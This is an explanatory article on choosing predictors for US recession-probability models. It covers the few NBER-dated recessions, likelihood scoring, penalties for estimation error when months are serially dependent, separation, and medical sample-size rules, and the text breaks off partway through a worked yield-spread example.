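# Choosing Predictors for Recession Forecasts: Better Fit against Estimation Error When Recessions Are Few

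## The forecast and the few recessions behind it

Recession forecasting means estimating, from present data, the probability that an economy will be in recession at some later date. For the United States, the usual inputs are monthly series such as interest rates, employment, share prices and credit conditions, and the usual method is a regression that converts some of them into a probability. Economists have hundreds of such series to choose from, but only nine recessions since 1960 to guide the choice. Adding a predictor always improves the fit to those nine recessions but often makes the forecast of the next one worse.

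The term "recession forecast" is used for two different predictions. The first is whether the economy will be in recession in the particular month h months from now. Billakanti and Shin (2025), in *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction*, forecast this for h equal to 3, 6 and 12, and the New York Fed's *Probability of US Recession Predicted by Treasury Spread* (2026) does so for h equal to 12. The second is whether a recession will occur at any time in the next twelve months. Puglia and Tucker (2020), in *Machine Learning, the Treasury Yield Curve and Recession Forecasting*, forecast this, as does Wright (2006), using quarterly data, in *The Yield Curve and Predicting Recessions*.

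The probability of a recession in a particular month can differ greatly from the probability of one at any time during a year. When ten-year and three-month Treasury yields are equal, the New York Fed's formula gives a 30 per cent chance of recession in the month a year ahead. Wright's model gives a 61 per cent chance of a recession at some point in the next four quarters, according to the table in Econbrowser's *The yield curve and predicting recessions* (2006). The two models use different samples, but much of the gap comes from the different periods they cover. In Puglia and Tucker's data, 14.0 per cent of months are recession months, while 25.4 per cent of months have a recession at some point in the following twelve.

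### Who dates recessions, and how late

The recession dates come from a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, and the US government publishes none of its own. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* describes a recession as a marked fall in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months, though a very deep fall can count even if it is short, as in 2020. The committee has no fixed formula. It looks at six monthly series and in recent decades has put the most weight on payroll employment and real personal income without government transfers. It does not use the newspaper rule of two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, which the 2001 recession did not meet.

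The NBER lists these recessions since 1960. Each length runs from the month after the peak through the trough, so the peak month belongs to the expansion.

| Peak | Trough | Length (months) | Expansion before it (months) | Peak announced after (months) | Trough announced after (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1960 | February 1961 | 10 | 24 | – | – |
| December 1969 | November 1970 | 11 | 106 | – | – |
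| November 1973 | March 1975 | 16 | 36 | – | – |
| January 1980 | July 1980 | 6 | 58 | 5 | 12 |
| July 1981 | November 1982 | 16 | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| July 1990 | March 1991 | 8 | 92 | 9 | 21 |
| March 2001 | November 2001 | 8 | 120 | 8 | 20 |
| December 2007 | June 2009 | 18 | 73 | 12 | 15 |
| February 2020 | April 2020 | 2 | 128 | 4 | 15 |

The committee was formed in 1978, so the first three rows have no formal announcement. In three of the last four recessions, it announced the peak in the recession's final month or later. Forecasters who fit a model in real time can therefore mislabel recent months. A forecaster who updated a model in November 2008, and coded every month without an announced recession as an expansion month, would have mislabeled eleven recession months.

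By the start of December 2026 the list had no tenth entry. In mid-2026, NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* still gave February 2020 as the latest peak. On 25 November, Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) put third-quarter GDP growth at an annual rate of 4.2 per cent and mentioned no new recession, though consumption had been flat for two months. *The seeds of the next recession are being sown* (Pringle, 2026) reports a booming economy that looks late in its cycle. Given the committee's delays, a peak in the autumn of 2026 could easily not be announced until well into 2027. The growth figures make such a peak unlikely, but it is still better to treat the most recent months as unlabelled than as zeros.

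Turning peaks and troughs into a monthly series of 0s and 1s also requires deciding whether to count the peak month as part of the recession. The usual version of the St. Louis Fed's *NBER based Recession Indicators for the United States* starts each recession in the month after the peak, which gives 95 recession months since 1960. Counting the peak months too gives 104. Puglia and Tucker use a series that includes them. In their sample, 14.0 per cent of the 558 months, or 78, are recession months, against 72 in the table for the same six recessions. This small difference is enough to stop two people from reproducing each other's results.

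### From predictors to a probability

Logit and probit models both begin with a weighted sum of the predictors,

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ,

which can take any value, and both squeeze it into the range between 0 and 1:

- logit: p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
- probit: p = Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

The logit and the probit both give 0.5 at z = 0. At z = −1 the logit gives 0.27 and the probit 0.16, so a logit needs larger coefficients to produce the same probabilities. When the two are fitted to the same data, their probabilities rarely differ by much.

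The benchmark that any richer model has to beat is a simple one with a single predictor, the term spread, which is a long-term Treasury yield minus a short-term one. If the ten-year yield is 4.2 per cent and the three-month yield is 3.4 per cent, the spread is 0.8 percentage points. Wright gives the standard reason why the spread should predict recessions. Apart from the extra return that investors want for holding long bonds, a long yield is roughly the average short rate they expect over the coming years. A short rate above the long one therefore means that monetary policy is tight compared with what investors expect later.

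The New York Fed's benchmark is a probit model with z = −0.5333 − 0.6330 × spread, fitted on data from 1959 to 2009. In July 2026 the spread averaged 0.7822, so z = −1.028 and the chance of recession in July 2027 is Φ(z) = 15.2 per cent. A spread of −1 would have given 54 per cent.

Fitting such a model means finding the coefficients that make the observed history most probable. Let yₜ be 1 if the outcome forecast at month t was a recession and 0 if it was not. The log-likelihood is

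ℓ = Σ [ yₜ ln pₜ + (1 − yₜ) ln(1 − pₜ) ],

so each month contributes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what then happened. The unit is the nat. A perfect forecast contributes zero, and everything else contributes a negative number. Here are three months under two forecasts:

| Month | Outcome | Forecast A | Contribution | Forecast B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
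| 1 | expansion | 0.10 | −0.105 | 0.25 | −0.288 |
| 2 | expansion | 0.20 | −0.223 | 0.25 | −0.288 |
| 3 | recession | 0.02 | −3.912 | 0.25 | −1.386 |
| Sum | | | −4.24 | | −1.96 |

Forecast A scores better than B in two of the three months but much worse overall. Its confident miss in month 3 makes up 92 per cent of its total loss, and the three outcomes together are about ten times as probable under B. If A had put the chance of recession in month 3 at 0.001, its loss for that month alone would have been 6.9 nats. Maximising the sum of log probabilities therefore strongly favours raising the probability in the few recession months that the model would otherwise miss. When a new predictor improves the fit, much of the improvement often comes from a handful of months like these.

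### Scoring a forecast

An in-sample score is computed on the data used to fit the model, and an out-of-sample score on data left out of the fitting. Billakanti and Shin fit their models on 1960 to 1989, forecast January 1990, add a month to the data, refit and forecast the next month. Their score for 1991 is out-of-sample, while a score for 1985 from the first fit would be in-sample. The log score is the out-of-sample log-likelihood divided by the number of months. It would be −1.41 for forecast A above and −0.65 for B if the forecaster had left those three months out of the fitting. The base rate, the share of all months that are recession months, provides a useful comparison. From January 1960 to November 2026 it is 95 out of 803, or 11.8 per cent, and forecasting that figure every month would give an average score of −0.364.

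Part of the gap between the two kinds of score is estimation risk, the accuracy a forecaster can expect to lose because the coefficients are estimates. Suppose the true chance of recession is 12 per cent every month. A forecaster whose sample happened to contain few recessions might estimate 5 per cent, and would lose on average 0.038 nats a month compared with someone who knows the true chance. A forecaster whose sample contained many might estimate 19 per cent and lose 0.018. Errors in either direction reduce accuracy, so they do not cancel, and each additional coefficient adds its own estimation error.

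*How Uncertain Is the Estimated Probability of a Future Recession?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025) reports that in April 2025 a term-spread model put the chance of a recession starting within a year at about 51 per cent. Richard Crump and Nikolay Gospodinov re-estimated the model on 999 reshuffled versions of the data and got a 68 per cent band from 39 to 64 per cent. They attribute its width partly to the rarity of recessions. Adding one more yield-curve predictor raised the estimate to 75 per cent, outside the band. The band reflects uncertainty about the coefficients but not about which predictors belong in the model, which may well be larger.

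Three other measures of accuracy appear throughout this literature, and one example illustrates all three. It covers ten months, two of them recession months. The model assigned recession probabilities of 0.40 and 0.25 to the recession months, and 0.60, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 to the eight expansion months.

- ROC AUC is the chance that a random recession month has a higher probability than a random expansion month. There are 2 × 8 = 16 such pairs, and the model orders 13 of them correctly, which gives 0.81.
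- PR AUC is the area under the curve of precision (the share of alarms that were right) against recall (the share of recession months caught). Going down the list from the highest probability, the first recession month is in second place, where precision is 1/2, and the second is in fourth place, where it is 2/4. The average is 0.50.
- The Brier score is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome. The 0.40 month contributes 0.6² = 0.36, the 0.60 month also 0.36, and so on, for a mean of 0.144.

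| Measure | Model | Always 0.20 (the base rate) | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.81 | 0.50 | 1 |
| PR AUC | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.144 | 0.160 | 0 |
| Log score | −0.416 | −0.500 | 0 |

The ROC AUC looks high because most expansion months are easy to rank below the recession months. The PR AUC is lower because there are so few recession months that the two false alarms near the top of the list reduce it sharply. Both areas depend only on how the probabilities are ranked, so halving all ten would leave them unchanged but worsen the Brier score to about 0.15.

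Billakanti and Shin compare their Brier scores with 0.25, the score of a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent, which is far too lenient a benchmark for recessions. By the NBER dates, a forecaster who gave the 1960–1989 base rate (59 months in 360, or 16.4 per cent) every month from 1990 to 2024 would have scored about 0.084. The best of their main twelve-month-ahead models scored 0.086, so none of them beat this constant forecast. Those models still rank months usefully, with a PR AUC of up to 0.40 against 0.086 for random guessing. At three months ahead their best model scored 0.049, a real improvement on the constant forecast. How far to trust such differences with so few recessions is harder to judge, and depends on how much information the months contain.

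### Months and episodes

Some data series start late, lags use up early months, and the latest outcomes are not yet known, so the 803 months since 1960 typically shrink to about 700. These months are far from independent. If they were 700 independent cases, with about 80 recessions among them, a model with ten predictors would be quite reasonable.

Recession months come in runs. Of the 95 since 1960, 86 were immediately followed by another, or about 90 per cent. An expansion month is followed by a recession month only 1.3 per cent of the time. The difference between the two rates, 0.89, is the correlation r between one month's outcome and the next. In a series like this, the variance of an estimated average is about (1 + r)/(1 − r) times what it would be if the months were independent. This factor, called the design effect, is 17.5 here, so 700 months estimate the base rate about as precisely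 as 40 independent months would.

The predictors move slowly too. Puglia and Tucker report that their term spread has a standard deviation of 140 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) but typically moves only about 40 basis points in a month, which implies a month-to-month correlation of about 0.96. For a coefficient that links two persistent series, a rough design effect replaces r in the formula with the product of the two series' month-to-month correlations, which gives about 13. So 700 months carry about as much information as 54 independent ones. At the base rate, six or seven of those would be recession months, which is close to the number of recession episodes.

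Overlapping forecast windows add to the problem of having few recessions when the target is a recession at any time in the next twelve months. The windows of two consecutive monthly forecasts share eleven months, and each recession produces eleven more positive outcomes than it has months. The pandemic recession of 2020 lasted two months but produces thirteen positive outcomes, for forecasts made from March 2019 to March 2020. Fitting a model to these outcomes links bond-market conditions in spring 2019 to the pandemic recession a year later.

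The formula for ℓ assumes independent errors, so with overlapping windows it is no longer the true log-likelihood. Maximising it still gives usable coefficients under fairly general conditions, but the ordinary standard errors are wrong. Wright replaces them with standard errors that allow for correlation between neighbouring quarters, which corrects the stated uncertainty but adds no information. Wright's out-of-sample forecasts begin in 1980 and cover four recessions, which Wright considers too few for strong conclusions about which model is better. Billakanti and Shin's test period also has four recessions, with 36 recession months in total, 18 of them from the recession of 2007–2009.

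## What another predictor adds to the fit and costs in estimation error

Suppose a forecaster adds monthly rainfall in Lisbon, which has nothing to do with recessions, to the term-spread model. The true coefficient on rainfall is zero, but the estimated one will not be, because average rainfall before nine recessions will, by chance, differ slightly from normal. The model then fits past data slightly better but forecasts slightly worse. On average, the gain in fit and the loss in forecast accuracy are equal, and a forecaster can calculate their size.

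### Half a nat each way

Suppose we estimate one useless coefficient, such as the one on rainfall, from n independent months. We call the estimate θ̂, and we call the value that would give the best average score over an unlimited run of months θ₀. For rainfall, θ₀ is zero.

1. Near its highest point, a log-likelihood is close to a parabola. Moving from θ̂ to θ₀ lowers it by about ½nJ(θ̂ − θ₀)². Here J is the curvature per month: how sharply the fit worsens as the coefficient moves away from its best value.
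2. The estimate misses θ₀ by a random error. If the months are independent and the model has the right form, the variance of that error is 1/(nJ).
3. The average of (θ̂ − θ₀)² is therefore 1/(nJ), and fitting the useless coefficient raises the log-likelihood by ½ × nJ × 1/(nJ) = ½ nat on average.
4. On n new months the expected log-likelihood peaks at θ₀, with the same curvature. Forecasting with θ̂ therefore costs ½nJ(θ̂ − θ₀)² once more, and this also averages ½ nat.

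With K useless coefficients, the average gain in fit and the average loss from estimation error are both K/2 nats. The gain and loss also match in each sample because the same squared error appears in steps 3 and 4. If rainfall happened to improve the fit by 3 nats, the forecaster should expect to lose about 3 nats over the next n months by including it.

*Noise Fit, Estimation Error and a Sharpe Information Criterion* (2016), a paper on measuring investment performance, uses the names "noise fit" for the gain and "estimation error" for the loss. The gap between a model's in-sample and out-of-sample scores also contains the luck of the particular sample, as the derivation in *Information-Corrected Estimation* (2018) makes explicit, but that luck averages zero. The expected gap is therefore K nats. Hirotugu Akaike's criterion, published in the early 1970s, subtracts it:

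AIC = −2ℓ + 2K,

where the factor of −2 is only a convention and the model with the lowest value wins. In terms of the log-likelihood, an extra coefficient has to raise the in-sample fit by more than 1 nat.

Suppose the new predictors are related to recessions and would improve the log score by g nats a month if the forecaster knew their coefficients exactly. The expected gain is then ng + K/2 in-sample and ng − K/2 on new data, so the predictors improve the expected score on new data only if ng exceeds K/2. With 700 independent months and one coefficient, g has to exceed 0.0007 nats a month, which is tiny compared with the 0.364 that a forecaster loses by always giving the base rate. If the months were independent, almost any predictor with some connection to recessions would be worth including.

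K counts free coefficients, not data series. The term spread uses two yields but only one coefficient, because the forecaster fixes their relative weights at +1 and −1. Estimating the weights instead, as in a fitted yield spread, raises K without adding a series. Extra lags and squared terms do the same.

Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013), in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*, point out that corrections of this kind are right "at best only in expectation", so they may be wrong in a given case. Even under ideal conditions, about 16 per cent of useless predictors raise the log-likelihood by more than 1 nat and so pass Akaike's test.

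### What dependent months do to the penalty

Step 2 fails for recession data because neighbouring months are not independent. In 1976, Kei Takeuchi generalized Akaike's argument by dropping the assumption that the model is correct. The penalty then depends on two matrices.

J is the curvature from step 1, now with a row and a column for every coefficient. A large J means even small changes in the coefficients would noticeably worsen the fit.

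V describes how noisy the evidence is. As a coefficient increases, each month's log probability rises or falls at some rate. At θ₀ these rates are positive in some months and negative in others, they average zero, and V is their variance. In a correct model with independent months, V equals J.

The variance of the estimates is J⁻¹VJ⁻¹/n, a formula that *Information criteria for non-normalized models* (2019) sets out and that statisticians call the sandwich. For a single coefficient it reduces to V/(nJ²). Putting that into steps 3 and 4 gives an average gain of V/(2J) and an average loss of V/(2J). For K coefficients each becomes ½ tr(J⁻¹V), where the trace tr is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal, and Takeuchi's criterion is

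TIC = −2ℓ + 2 tr(J⁻¹V).

When V equals J the trace is K, and the formula turns back into Akaike's.

Takeuchi assumed independent observations, but for monthly recession data V must also include the covariances between each month's noise and that of nearby months. Estrella and Rodrigues (1998), in *Consistent Covariance Matrix Estimation In Probit Models with Autocorrelated Errors*, worked this out for probit models, with recession forecasts over overlapping horizons as a leading example. They estimate V by summing the covariances over several lags. When a slow-moving predictor and a persistent outcome push the estimate in the same direction month after month, the errors accumulate instead of cancelling, and V can be many times larger than J.

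The ratio V/J for a single coefficient is the design effect D. If every coefficient has the same design effect, the trace is KD, and the gain and the loss are each KD/2.

| One useless coefficient, 700 months | D = 1 | D = 13 | D = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in the in-sample log-likelihood (nats) | 0.5 | 6.5 | 10 |
| Average loss on 700 new months (nats) | 0.5 | 6.5 | 10 |
| True gain per month at which the predictor pays | 0.0007 | 0.0093 | 0.0143 |

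The earlier rough figure of 13 applies to the term spread and a recession in a particular month. For a recession at any time in the next twelve months, the outcome's month-to-month correlation is about 0.94. Combined with the spread's 0.96, this gives a figure of roughly 20. Both figures are somewhat too high if the benchmark already accounts for part of the persistence.

With D = 20, a useless series typically improves the fit by 10 nats, ten times the gain that Akaike's criterion requires. Ordinary significance tests fail in the same way. The usual test compares the likelihood-ratio statistic, which is twice the gain in log-likelihood, with 3.84, a value that only 5 per cent of useless predictors should exceed. With D = 13, about 59 per cent would exceed it.

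Physicists have the same problem when they fit strongly correlated data as if the points were independent. In *Towards fully bayesian analyses in Lattice QCD* (2023), a paper on simulating the strong nuclear force, doing so raises Takeuchi's effective number of parameters from the number actually fitted toward the number of data points.

V is hard to estimate. According to *Combining predictions from linear models when training and test inputs differ* (2014), the usual estimate of the trace has such a large variance that it is somewhat unreliable in practice, even for independent data. Estrella and Rodrigues tested their corrections on 10,000 simulated samples for each design. With 100 observations, none of the methods worked very well when both the predictor and the errors were positively correlated over time. The corrections did much better with 500 or 1,000 observations, but the correlation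 of the errors in those simulations was at most 0.5. They add that when errors are more persistent, with a correlation of around 0.8, the bias can remain large even in large samples. Recession data are closer to that case.

The forecaster can use simulation instead. This means keeping the real recession dates, generating a thousand artificial series with the same month-to-month correlation as the candidate predictor, and adding each separately to the benchmark. Because these series have no forecasting value, their average likelihood gain estimates D/2 directly. This method needs neither the parabola of step 1 nor an estimate of V. However, it treats the recession dates as fixed, and there are still only nine of them.

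### The price of searching

So far the forecaster has chosen the added predictor in advance. In practice people try many predictors and keep the one that fits best. Even if all of them are useless, the best one fits much better than a typical one.

Suppose there are 100 useless predictors, independent of one another, and assume for now that months are independent too. Each predictor has a 0.69 per cent chance of a likelihood-ratio statistic above 7.3, so the chance that all 100 stay below 7.3 is 0.9931 to the hundredth power, or about one half. The median of the largest of the 100 statistics is therefore about 7.3, which would give a p-value of 0.007 for a predictor tested on its own.

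| Useless predictors tried | Median likelihood-ratio statistic of the best | Its p-value if considered alone | Statistic needed for a 5 per cent test that allows for the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.07 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 7.3 | 0.007 | 12.1 |
| 500 | 10.2 | 0.0014 | 15.1 |

A statistic of 7.3 corresponds to a log-likelihood gain of 3.65 nats. For a useless predictor, the expected loss on the next n months equals the gain, so it is also about 3.65 nats. The gap between past and future performance is then 7.3 nats, while Akaike's criterion subtracts only 1 for the single coefficient selected. Dependence between months multiplies both the gain and the loss. With D = 13, the median statistic for the best of 100 predictors would be near 95, although the parabola is a poor approximation that far out and the true number is probably lower.

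Real candidates are also correlated, since most economic series rise and fall with the business cycle, so 100 of them amount to fewer than 100 independent attempts. But a search usually covers more than a list of series. Trying each one at several lags, in levels and in growth rates, and from different starting dates can multiply the attempts by ten or more. The same problem arises in medicine, where Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020) write in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* that overfitting depends on all the predictor parameters a researcher considered, including those left out of the final equation. A forecaster who reports four predictors after trying sixty therefore has to account for sixty. Even that count misses some of the search, because later forecasters inherit ideas about which series work from economists who examined the same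 recessions.

### When the coefficients run to infinity

With few recessions and several predictors, a model can fit so well that maximum likelihood gives no finite estimates. Suppose some weighted sum of the predictors is higher in every recession month than in any expansion month, a condition called complete separation. Doubling all the coefficients, with the intercept adjusted to match, then moves the fitted probabilities closer to 1 in every recession month and closer to 0 in every expansion month. Each further doubling raises the log-likelihood closer to zero, so it never reaches a maximum. *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* recounts Albert and Anderson's proof that finite estimates exist only if no weighted sum separates the outcomes this way. The paper attributes separation to strong effects and to scarce information, for instance when one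 outcome is rare.

In a small example, a predictor x equals −2 and −1 in two recession months and 1, 2 and 3 in three expansion months. The model is a logit with z = −bx and no intercept.

| Slope b | Log-likelihood | Forecast at x = −0.3 | Log-likelihood with Firth's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.93 | 57% | −0.68 |
| 1.3 | −0.65 | 60% | −0.63 |
| 2 | −0.29 | 65% | −0.79 |
| 5 | −0.014 | 82% | −2.16 |
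| 10 | −0.0001 | 95% | −4.65 |

The log-likelihood improves with each row of the table, while the forecast for a new month just below zero rises from just over 50 per cent to near certainty. Five observations cannot justify a 95 per cent forecast in a region that contains none of them.

A real recession dataset can come close to this. From 1960 to 1989 the United States had five recessions and six expansions, counting the expansions at either end. If a forecaster averaged each predictor over each of those eleven phases, five predictors made of pure noise would have roughly an even chance of separating the recessions from the expansions perfectly. For the nineteen phases since 1960, it would take about nine predictors to have the same chance. Individual months are harder to separate than averages, but less so when the predictors move slowly, because they then vary little within a phase. A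 single variable is enough if it is non-zero only in recession months. For example, an indicator for pandemic lockdowns, equal to 1 only in March and April 2020, would get an infinite coefficient in a model of the current month.

Software does not always make separation obvious. *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization* notes that programs may print finite coefficients for separated data, but that the values depend on when each program stops its calculation. *Evaluating variable selection methods for multivariable regression models*, a protocol for a simulation study, recommends checking for extremely large standard errors, since even one indicates separation.

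David Firth's correction, which Firth devised to reduce bias in small samples, replaces the log-likelihood with

ℓ*(β) = ℓ(β) + ½ ln |I(β)|,

as *Aggregation-Sensitive Mortality Associations and Firth Penalized Logistic Regression After Hip Fracture Surgery* writes it. I(β) is the information matrix, which is the curvature J added up over the whole sample, and the bars denote its determinant, a single number that is large when the data pin down all the coefficients. In a logit each month contributes to I in proportion to p(1 − p). As the coefficients grow, every p approaches 0 or 1, these products vanish, and the logarithm of the determinant falls without limit. The penalty therefore outweighs the last small improvements in fit. In the example above, the corrected log-likelihood peaks at a slope of about 1.3, where the forecast at x = −0.3 is 60 per cent.

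Collecting more data would also end the separation. *Bring More Data!—A Good Advice?* found in simulations that sampling until separation disappeared performed adequately, but was less efficient than applying Firth's correction to the original sample. A recession forecaster has little choice but to use the original sample, since new recessions have arrived only about once every seven years. Firth's method produces probability forecasts that are biased on average, so the simulation protocol re-estimates the intercept to remove the bias. Firth's correction also leaves most of the estimation error in place, and reducing that error takes stronger shrinkage.

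### Sample-size rules from medicine

Doctors build similar models to predict death or disease, often from few cases, and medical statisticians have studied how many cases a model needs. The oldest rule of thumb is ten events per predictor, where an event is a patient with the outcome. It comes from simulations in the 1990s. Riley, Ensor and colleagues explain that these simulations mostly concerned the bias and precision of individual coefficients, not the accuracy of predictions. Other researchers have proposed 15, 20 or 50 events per predictor, and some fewer than ten. For machine-learning methods such as random forests, even 200 may leave serious overfitting.

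Riley, Snell and colleagues (2019), in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, replaced the single rule with three criteria:

- The shrinkage factor S should be at least 0.9. S is the number by which one should multiply the fitted coefficients to make them right for new patients, so 0.9 means that they are about 10 per cent too large.
- The share of variation that the model appears to explain should exceed the share it would explain in new patients by at most 0.05.
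- The sample should fix the overall risk to within 0.05 either way.

The first criterion rests on an approximation by Van Houwelingen and Le Cessie, S = 1 − p/LR, where p is the number of candidate coefficients (the K above, as long as it counts every candidate) and LR is the likelihood-ratio statistic of the whole model. A useless coefficient adds 1 to LR on average, so p/LR is the fraction of the apparent fit expected from noise. At Akaike's break-even point, LR is 2p and S is 0.5, so a model can just pass Akaike's test with coefficients twice as large as they should be. An S of 0.9 requires LR = 10p, or a log-likelihood gain of 5 nats per coefficient.

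Rearranging the approximation gives a minimum sample size:

n = p / [(S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S)].

R² here is the Cox–Snell R², 1 − e^(−LR/n), that the researcher expects in new data. With 20 coefficients, an expected R² of 0.1 and S = 0.9, the logarithm is ln(0.889) = −0.1178. The formula gives 20/0.01178 = 1,698 people, which matches Riley and colleagues' worked example.

A model with a higher expected R² needs fewer events per coefficient. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* calculates that a model with 19 coefficients, an outcome in 18.5 per cent of patients and an expected R² of 0.356 needs 488 patients, or 4.8 events per coefficient.

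Applying the formula to recessions requires guessing R². With a base rate of 11.8 per cent, the Cox–Snell R² cannot exceed 0.52, even for a perfect forecast. When little is known in advance, the medical papers use 15 per cent of the maximum as a cautious guess, or 0.078 here. The required sample is then 111 independent months per coefficient. If R² is 30 per cent of the maximum, 53 are enough. These sample sizes depend heavily on what the forecaster counts as a case.

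| Rule | Coefficients supported by 700 months, if independent | Coefficients supported by the same months at D = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten recession months per predictor | 8 | 0.6 |
| S of at least 0.9, model explains 15 per cent of the maximum | 6 | 0.5 |
| S of at least 0.9, model explains 30 per cent of the maximum | 13 | 1 |

The middle column resembles ordinary practice and looks reassuring. The right-hand column treats the 700 months as equivalent to 54 independent ones, with six or seven recession months among them. Counting recession episodes gives almost the same answer, since nine episodes at ten per predictor support only 0.9 of a predictor. The sample also fails the third criterion of Riley and colleagues. Estimating the base rate to within 5 percentage points takes 160 independent months, but for this purpose the sample is equivalent to only about 40, so the margin of error is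 about 10 points on either side of 11.8 per cent.

Riley and colleagues describe a model of death within a year among diabetic patients starting dialysis, fitted to 394 patients of whom 84 died. The model has seven predictors and a shrinkage factor of 0.903, so p/LR was roughly 0.1. This doesn't show that seven predictors are safe for a forecaster with about 80 recession months, because months are much less independent than patients. If the patients had been as dependent as months are, with D = 13, noise alone would have produced about 1.3 times the observed fit, and the fit would have been no evidence that the model predicted anything.

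The formula can give too small a sample even when cases are independent. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*, simulated models with ten predictors and searched for the smallest sample size at which S averaged at least 0.90 and fell below 0.80 no more than a fifth of the time. At a base rate of 10 per cent and an ROC AUC of 0.75, the formula gave 1,143 cases and the simulations 1,267. At an AUC of 0.90, the formula gave 366 and the simulations 693. In about 35 per cent of samples of 366 cases, the fit showed signs of near-separation, such as probabilities within a millionth of 0 or 1, although every calculation had formally converged. The results at 0.90 are the relevant ones for recession models that report an AUC around 0.9.

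The same researchers drew 1,492 people, the number the formula recommended, from a real dataset on strokes. The sample included 80 strokes, the model had 15 coefficients, and the estimated shrinkage factor was 0.80 instead of 0.90. They suspect that correlation among the real predictors reduced the information in the data. Macroeconomic series are also correlated with one another.

The right-hand column of the table is too strict a test for recession models. Taken literally, it rules out all of them, and perhaps the benchmark too. A shrinkage factor of 0.9 is a standard for tools that guide the treatment of individual patients, and a forecaster can gain from a predictor long before meeting it. The relevant condition for including a predictor is the break-even one, ng greater than KD/2. For one coefficient at D = 13, it requires a true gain of 6.5 nats over 700 months, out of the 255 that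 the base-rate forecast loses. The term spread has a further advantage that no formula in this literature includes, because there was an economic reason to expect both its relationship with recessions and the sign of that relationship.

### The case for richer models

A model loses accuracy through bias as well as estimation error. Leaving out a predictor that matters adds a bias loss of g nats every month, which does not shrink as data accumulate. The loss from estimation error, or variance, is KD/(2n) nats a month and does shrink. The comparison below is between the benchmark and a four-predictor model, assuming that D = 13 and that the three extra predictors are truly worth 0.030 nats a month together. Losses are measured against a forecaster who knows all four coefficients, and they ignore the intercept, which both models share.

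| Months of data | Benchmark: omission + estimation | Four predictors: estimation only |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 0.030 + 0.019 = 0.049 | 0.074 |
| 700 | 0.030 + 0.009 = 0.039 | 0.037 |
| 1,400 | 0.030 + 0.005 = 0.035 | 0.019 |

With 350 months of data, the benchmark is clearly better than the richer model. With 700, about what American forecasters have now, the two are nearly level, and with twice that, the richer model's loss is about half the benchmark's. So a test on forecasts made in the 1990s, from about 350 months of data, can correctly favour the benchmark and still be a poor guide to which model to use today.

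*Combining predictions from linear models* points out that Akaike's criterion rejects badly wrong models in large samples even when its penalty is somewhat off, because the loss from such models grows in proportion to the sample size while the penalty stays fixed. This answers a common objection, that the criterion assumes a correct model when no recession model is correct. The argument is weaker for recessions, where the effective sample is small and the penalty may be off by a factor of 13.

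One recession can be enough to justify a predictor. Suppose a credit series truly raises the forecast from 10 to 30 per cent in each month of an eight-month recession that the term spread would have missed. This improves the fit by 8 × ln 3 = 8.8 nats, more than the 6.5 nats lost to estimation error when one coefficient is added over 700 months at D = 13. Small false alarms can offset this gain. If the same series also raised the forecast from 5 to 6 per cent in each of 620 expansion months, it would lose 6.6 nats there, leaving a net gain of 2.2 nats, which is less than the loss from estimation error.

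Perhaps the best argument for using many predictors is that weak ones can be valuable together. Suppose each of 50 series would improve the fit by 0.002 nats a month on top of whatever the others supply. Estimating a single coefficient adds an expected error of 0.0093 nats a month, so a forecaster who tests the series one at a time will rightly reject all 50 and give up 0.10 nats a month, more than a quarter of the base-rate forecast's loss. Estimating 50 free coefficients would not help, because it would add 0.46 nats of error. An index that combined the series with weights fixed in advance would need only one coefficient, and it would improve the forecast if it kept even a tenth of their joint value.

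## A worked case: replacing the standard yield spread with a fitted one

The term spread's ten-year and three-month maturities and its fixed weights are conventions, and a forecaster could let the data choose both. Choi, Ge and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Yield Spread Selection in Predicting Recession Probabilities*. Their fitted spreads matched past recessions better than the standard spread did, but forecast later recessions much worse at short horizons. They attribute the worse forecasts to estimation error. Their tables support the result better than this explanation, because interest rates also fell a long way between the months they fitted and the months they forecast.

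### Nine yields and four models

The data are monthly averages of nine Treasury yields from June 1961 to July 2020, with maturities of three and six months and one, two, three, five, seven, ten and twenty years. Choi and colleagues fitted their models on the months up to December 1995, which contain five recessions. They then held the coefficients fixed and forecast January 1996 to July 2020, which contains three. The models forecast whether the economy will be in recession in one particular month, from three to 24 months ahead.

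There are reasons to expect freeing the coefficients to help. Wright pointed out that no theory requires a one-point rise in short-term rates to have the same predictive value as a one-point fall in expected future rates. Choi and colleagues add that the extra price investors pay for easily traded securities varies over time, especially for short-term Treasury bills, so the best short maturity is not obvious either.

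They compared four logit models, which separate the effect of changing the maturities from the effect of freeing the coefficients.

| Model | Yields | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | ten-year and three-month | equal and opposite |
| New maturities | the pair left by the L1 penalty | equal and opposite |
| Free coefficients | ten-year and three-month | estimated separately |
| Fully fitted | the pair left by the L1 penalty | estimated separately, under the penalty |

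### How the L1 penalty picks two yields

An L1 penalty charges a model for the absolute size of its coefficients. Instead of maximising the log-likelihood ℓ, the forecaster minimises

−ℓ + λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |b₉|),

where λ sets the price. Every unit of coefficient costs λ, however small the coefficient is. A coefficient therefore stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero would raise the log-likelihood by more than λ per unit.

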